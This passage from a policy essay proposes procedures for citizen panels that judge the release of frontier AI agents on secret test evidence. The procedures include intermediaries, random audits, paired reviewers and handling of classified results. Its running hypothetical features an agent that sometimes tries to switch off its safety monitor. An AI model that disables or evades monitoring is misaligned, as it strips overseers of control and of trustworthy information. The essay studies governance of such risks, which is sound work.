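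Judging from this invented case, the master leaves the most judgment to the members and the private adviser offers the least protection against mistakes, though a poor master could do worse than a good expert. The roles can also be combined, with the master answering questions in front of the panel and a separate adviser, who had not read the secret files, explaining technical terms.

The forum essay's division of labor suggests another approach, in which the panel sets a limit in advance and an expert reports whether the model is within it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using such limits either to make release decisions directly or to inform them. Members would not need to see most of the secret material, but the intermediary would still have influence. With a limit of attempts in 5 percent of tests, for example, the agent would pass on the last row of the table and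 fail on the third. The panel would therefore also have to decide which tests count before anyone saw the results.

### Checking the summary against the files

Both the developer and the critic should see the master's summary before the panel does. Each could attach a short objection, which the master would have to answer in writing. In the example, the critic might object that the summary reports long tasks as one group, and the developer that it understates the monitor's record. Panel members would then see where informed people disagree, even if they could not tell who was right.

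A developer could also use a right to object to censor the summary, by calling an embarrassing sentence a trade secret. A judge or inspector with access to the files should therefore rule on each proposed deletion, and the summary should mark where text was removed.

The inspector's other task would be to compare the summary with the original records. Drawing records at random would be a good way to catch a widespread mistake. If the master had put 60 of the 600 tests in the wrong group, a random check of 50 would find at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. But, as with the hostage files, it could easily miss rare items. The chance of missing all six attempts to switch off the monitor would be about 59 percent:

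(550/600) × (549/599) × (548/598) × (547/597) × (546/596) × (545/595) ≈ 0.59

The inspector should therefore read every record that the master, the developer or the critic flagged, as well as a random sample of the rest. In court the judge can do this, but few judges would have the technical background to do it alone. An inspector might likewise need the help of an engineer, who would also have to be cleared and trusted.

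### Would the intermediary become the decision-maker?

Critics could argue that a panel that depends on one reader will just approve what that reader thinks. Goodin and Niemeyer's small study of a citizens' jury gives this worry some support, because most of the change in attitudes came during the information stage. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), however, cites research that found citizen panels "are not easily manipulated by elite framing". This is reassuring for ordinary panels, whose members can hear rival witnesses and look things up at home, but it probably applies less well when the evidence is secret and members can do neither.

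A better reply is to compare the panel with the present system, in which executives decide and the public has no vote. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are setting society's tolerance for risk without democratic deliberation. Even if an intermediary shaped much of what the panel's members believed about the agent, the members would still decide how much danger to accept in return for its benefits, unless the intermediary decided for them, for instance by using words like "safe".

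The organizers could test in advance how much a panel's decision depends on its intermediary. They could give the same practice file to several qualified intermediaries and have each brief several panels. If the votes varied mostly with the intermediary, the members would not really be deciding. If panels with different intermediaries reached similar decisions, that would suggest the summaries carried the same information, though all the intermediaries could have made the same mistake.

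### Finding qualified people without ties

The people who can read these records well have often worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on developers for access. Recruiting the national breast implant panel took six months, even though that field has many more independent scientists. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, which would increase demand for the same small group of people.

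OpenAI suggests that experienced AI researchers serve temporarily at CAISI. This would bring in expertise quickly, but a researcher who expected to return to a developer would have a reason not to offend it. A one-year ban on working for a developer after leaving CAISI, like the ban for Google's technical committee, would reduce this conflict of interest.

If no suitable reviewer is free of ties, the organizers can pair two reviewers with opposing ties. The developer could nominate one and its critics the other. The reviewers would work independently, then write a joint statement of where they agreed and disagreed. Because their ties are opposed, they would be less likely to make the same errors.

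Using two reviewers increases the number of people who could leak the secret, and their disagreement could leave members no better off than a jury facing rival experts. The panel would need a rule for handling disagreement. If it treated disagreement as a reason to refuse, as the trial judge did in *Gissantaner*, a stubborn critic would have a veto. A fairer rule would let the panel order a further test on the disputed point, such as 200 more long tasks in the example.

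### Developers control what the intermediary sees

A developer could hand over the 600 tests and leave out 300 others. As in the earlier calculation about secret programs, adding reviewers would not help. The intermediary needs to search the developer's systems, or at least see a complete log of the tests the developer has run. It should also tell the panel about every request the developer refused.

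A release decision has an advantage over most lawsuits because the developer is asking for permission. The law can therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, and a panel that has not seen enough evidence can delay approval. The threat of delay is less likely to bring out evidence that nobody outside the company knows exists, so the law would also need to penalize concealment and protect employees who report it. OpenAI's blueprint includes protection for whistleblowers who report serious risks or violations of the law.

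Developers could reply that full access is dangerous because one careless reviewer could expose the monitor to attackers or a product to competitors. That risk justifies secure rooms, screening and criminal penalties for leaks. It is a weaker reason to let developers choose the evidence, because an intermediary can read a damaging record in a secure room as safely as a flattering one.

### Results that the government has classified

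If some of the tests used classified information, such as knowledge of how foreign hackers work, the executive branch would decide who could read the results. Congress could copy the law on the surveillance court's advisers and require the government to consider a few people for clearance in advance. Even under that law, the executive can refuse a clearance, and it is unsettled whether a judge could override the refusal.

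The executive may also want a particular answer. Its agencies might be customers for the model, and *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. A government that favored a release could refuse to clear a skeptical reviewer, and one that opposed it could cite classified dangers that nobody could examine.

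Outside researchers could partly solve this problem by repeating the tests without the classified material. They could set the agent tasks based on published attacks, and the cleared reviewer could say whether the classified results supported the same conclusion. If the government did not let any neutral person read a result, the panel could decide on the remaining evidence and say publicly that it had done so. That might be reckless if the missing result showed a grave danger, so a named official should be able to block the release on classified grounds for a limited time and take public responsibility for blocking it. The panel would play only a small part in such a case, which supports One Project's decision to keep assemblies out of individual classified operations.

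### What the public could check

People outside the panel would see a decision based on evidence they could not read, explained by someone they did not choose. A self-regulatory body would not solve this problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting one up to coordinate testing before release. Austin objects that it has no government regulator behind it, unlike the financial body on which the companies modeled it.

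Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule for the records that AI companies should keep of their important decisions. An outside supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. Anyone who withheld something from the summary would have to say why and for how long, and a government could classify the content of a record but not the fact that it exists. Applied to the panel, this rule would mean publishing the question, the vote, the summary, the objections and a list of what the intermediary asked for and did not receive. The public could then check whether the panel had followed its procedure, but not whether the summary was true.

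Later publication could help with the second part. Once the developer had replaced the monitor, most of the 600 records would lose their value to attackers, and outside researchers could compare the records with what the members had been told. The intermediary could also file predictions with the inspector, such as the expected number of attempts per 10,000 long tasks in the first six months. Comparing these predictions with the actual numbers would build the kind of track record Goldman favors. This comparison would work only if the developer had to report attempts after release, and only for models the panel had allowed, since nobody would learn how a blocked model would have behaved.

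Some records, such as instructions for making a weapon, might never be safe to publish. The inspector could instead let a second team of cleared reviewers repeat the work years later and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions.
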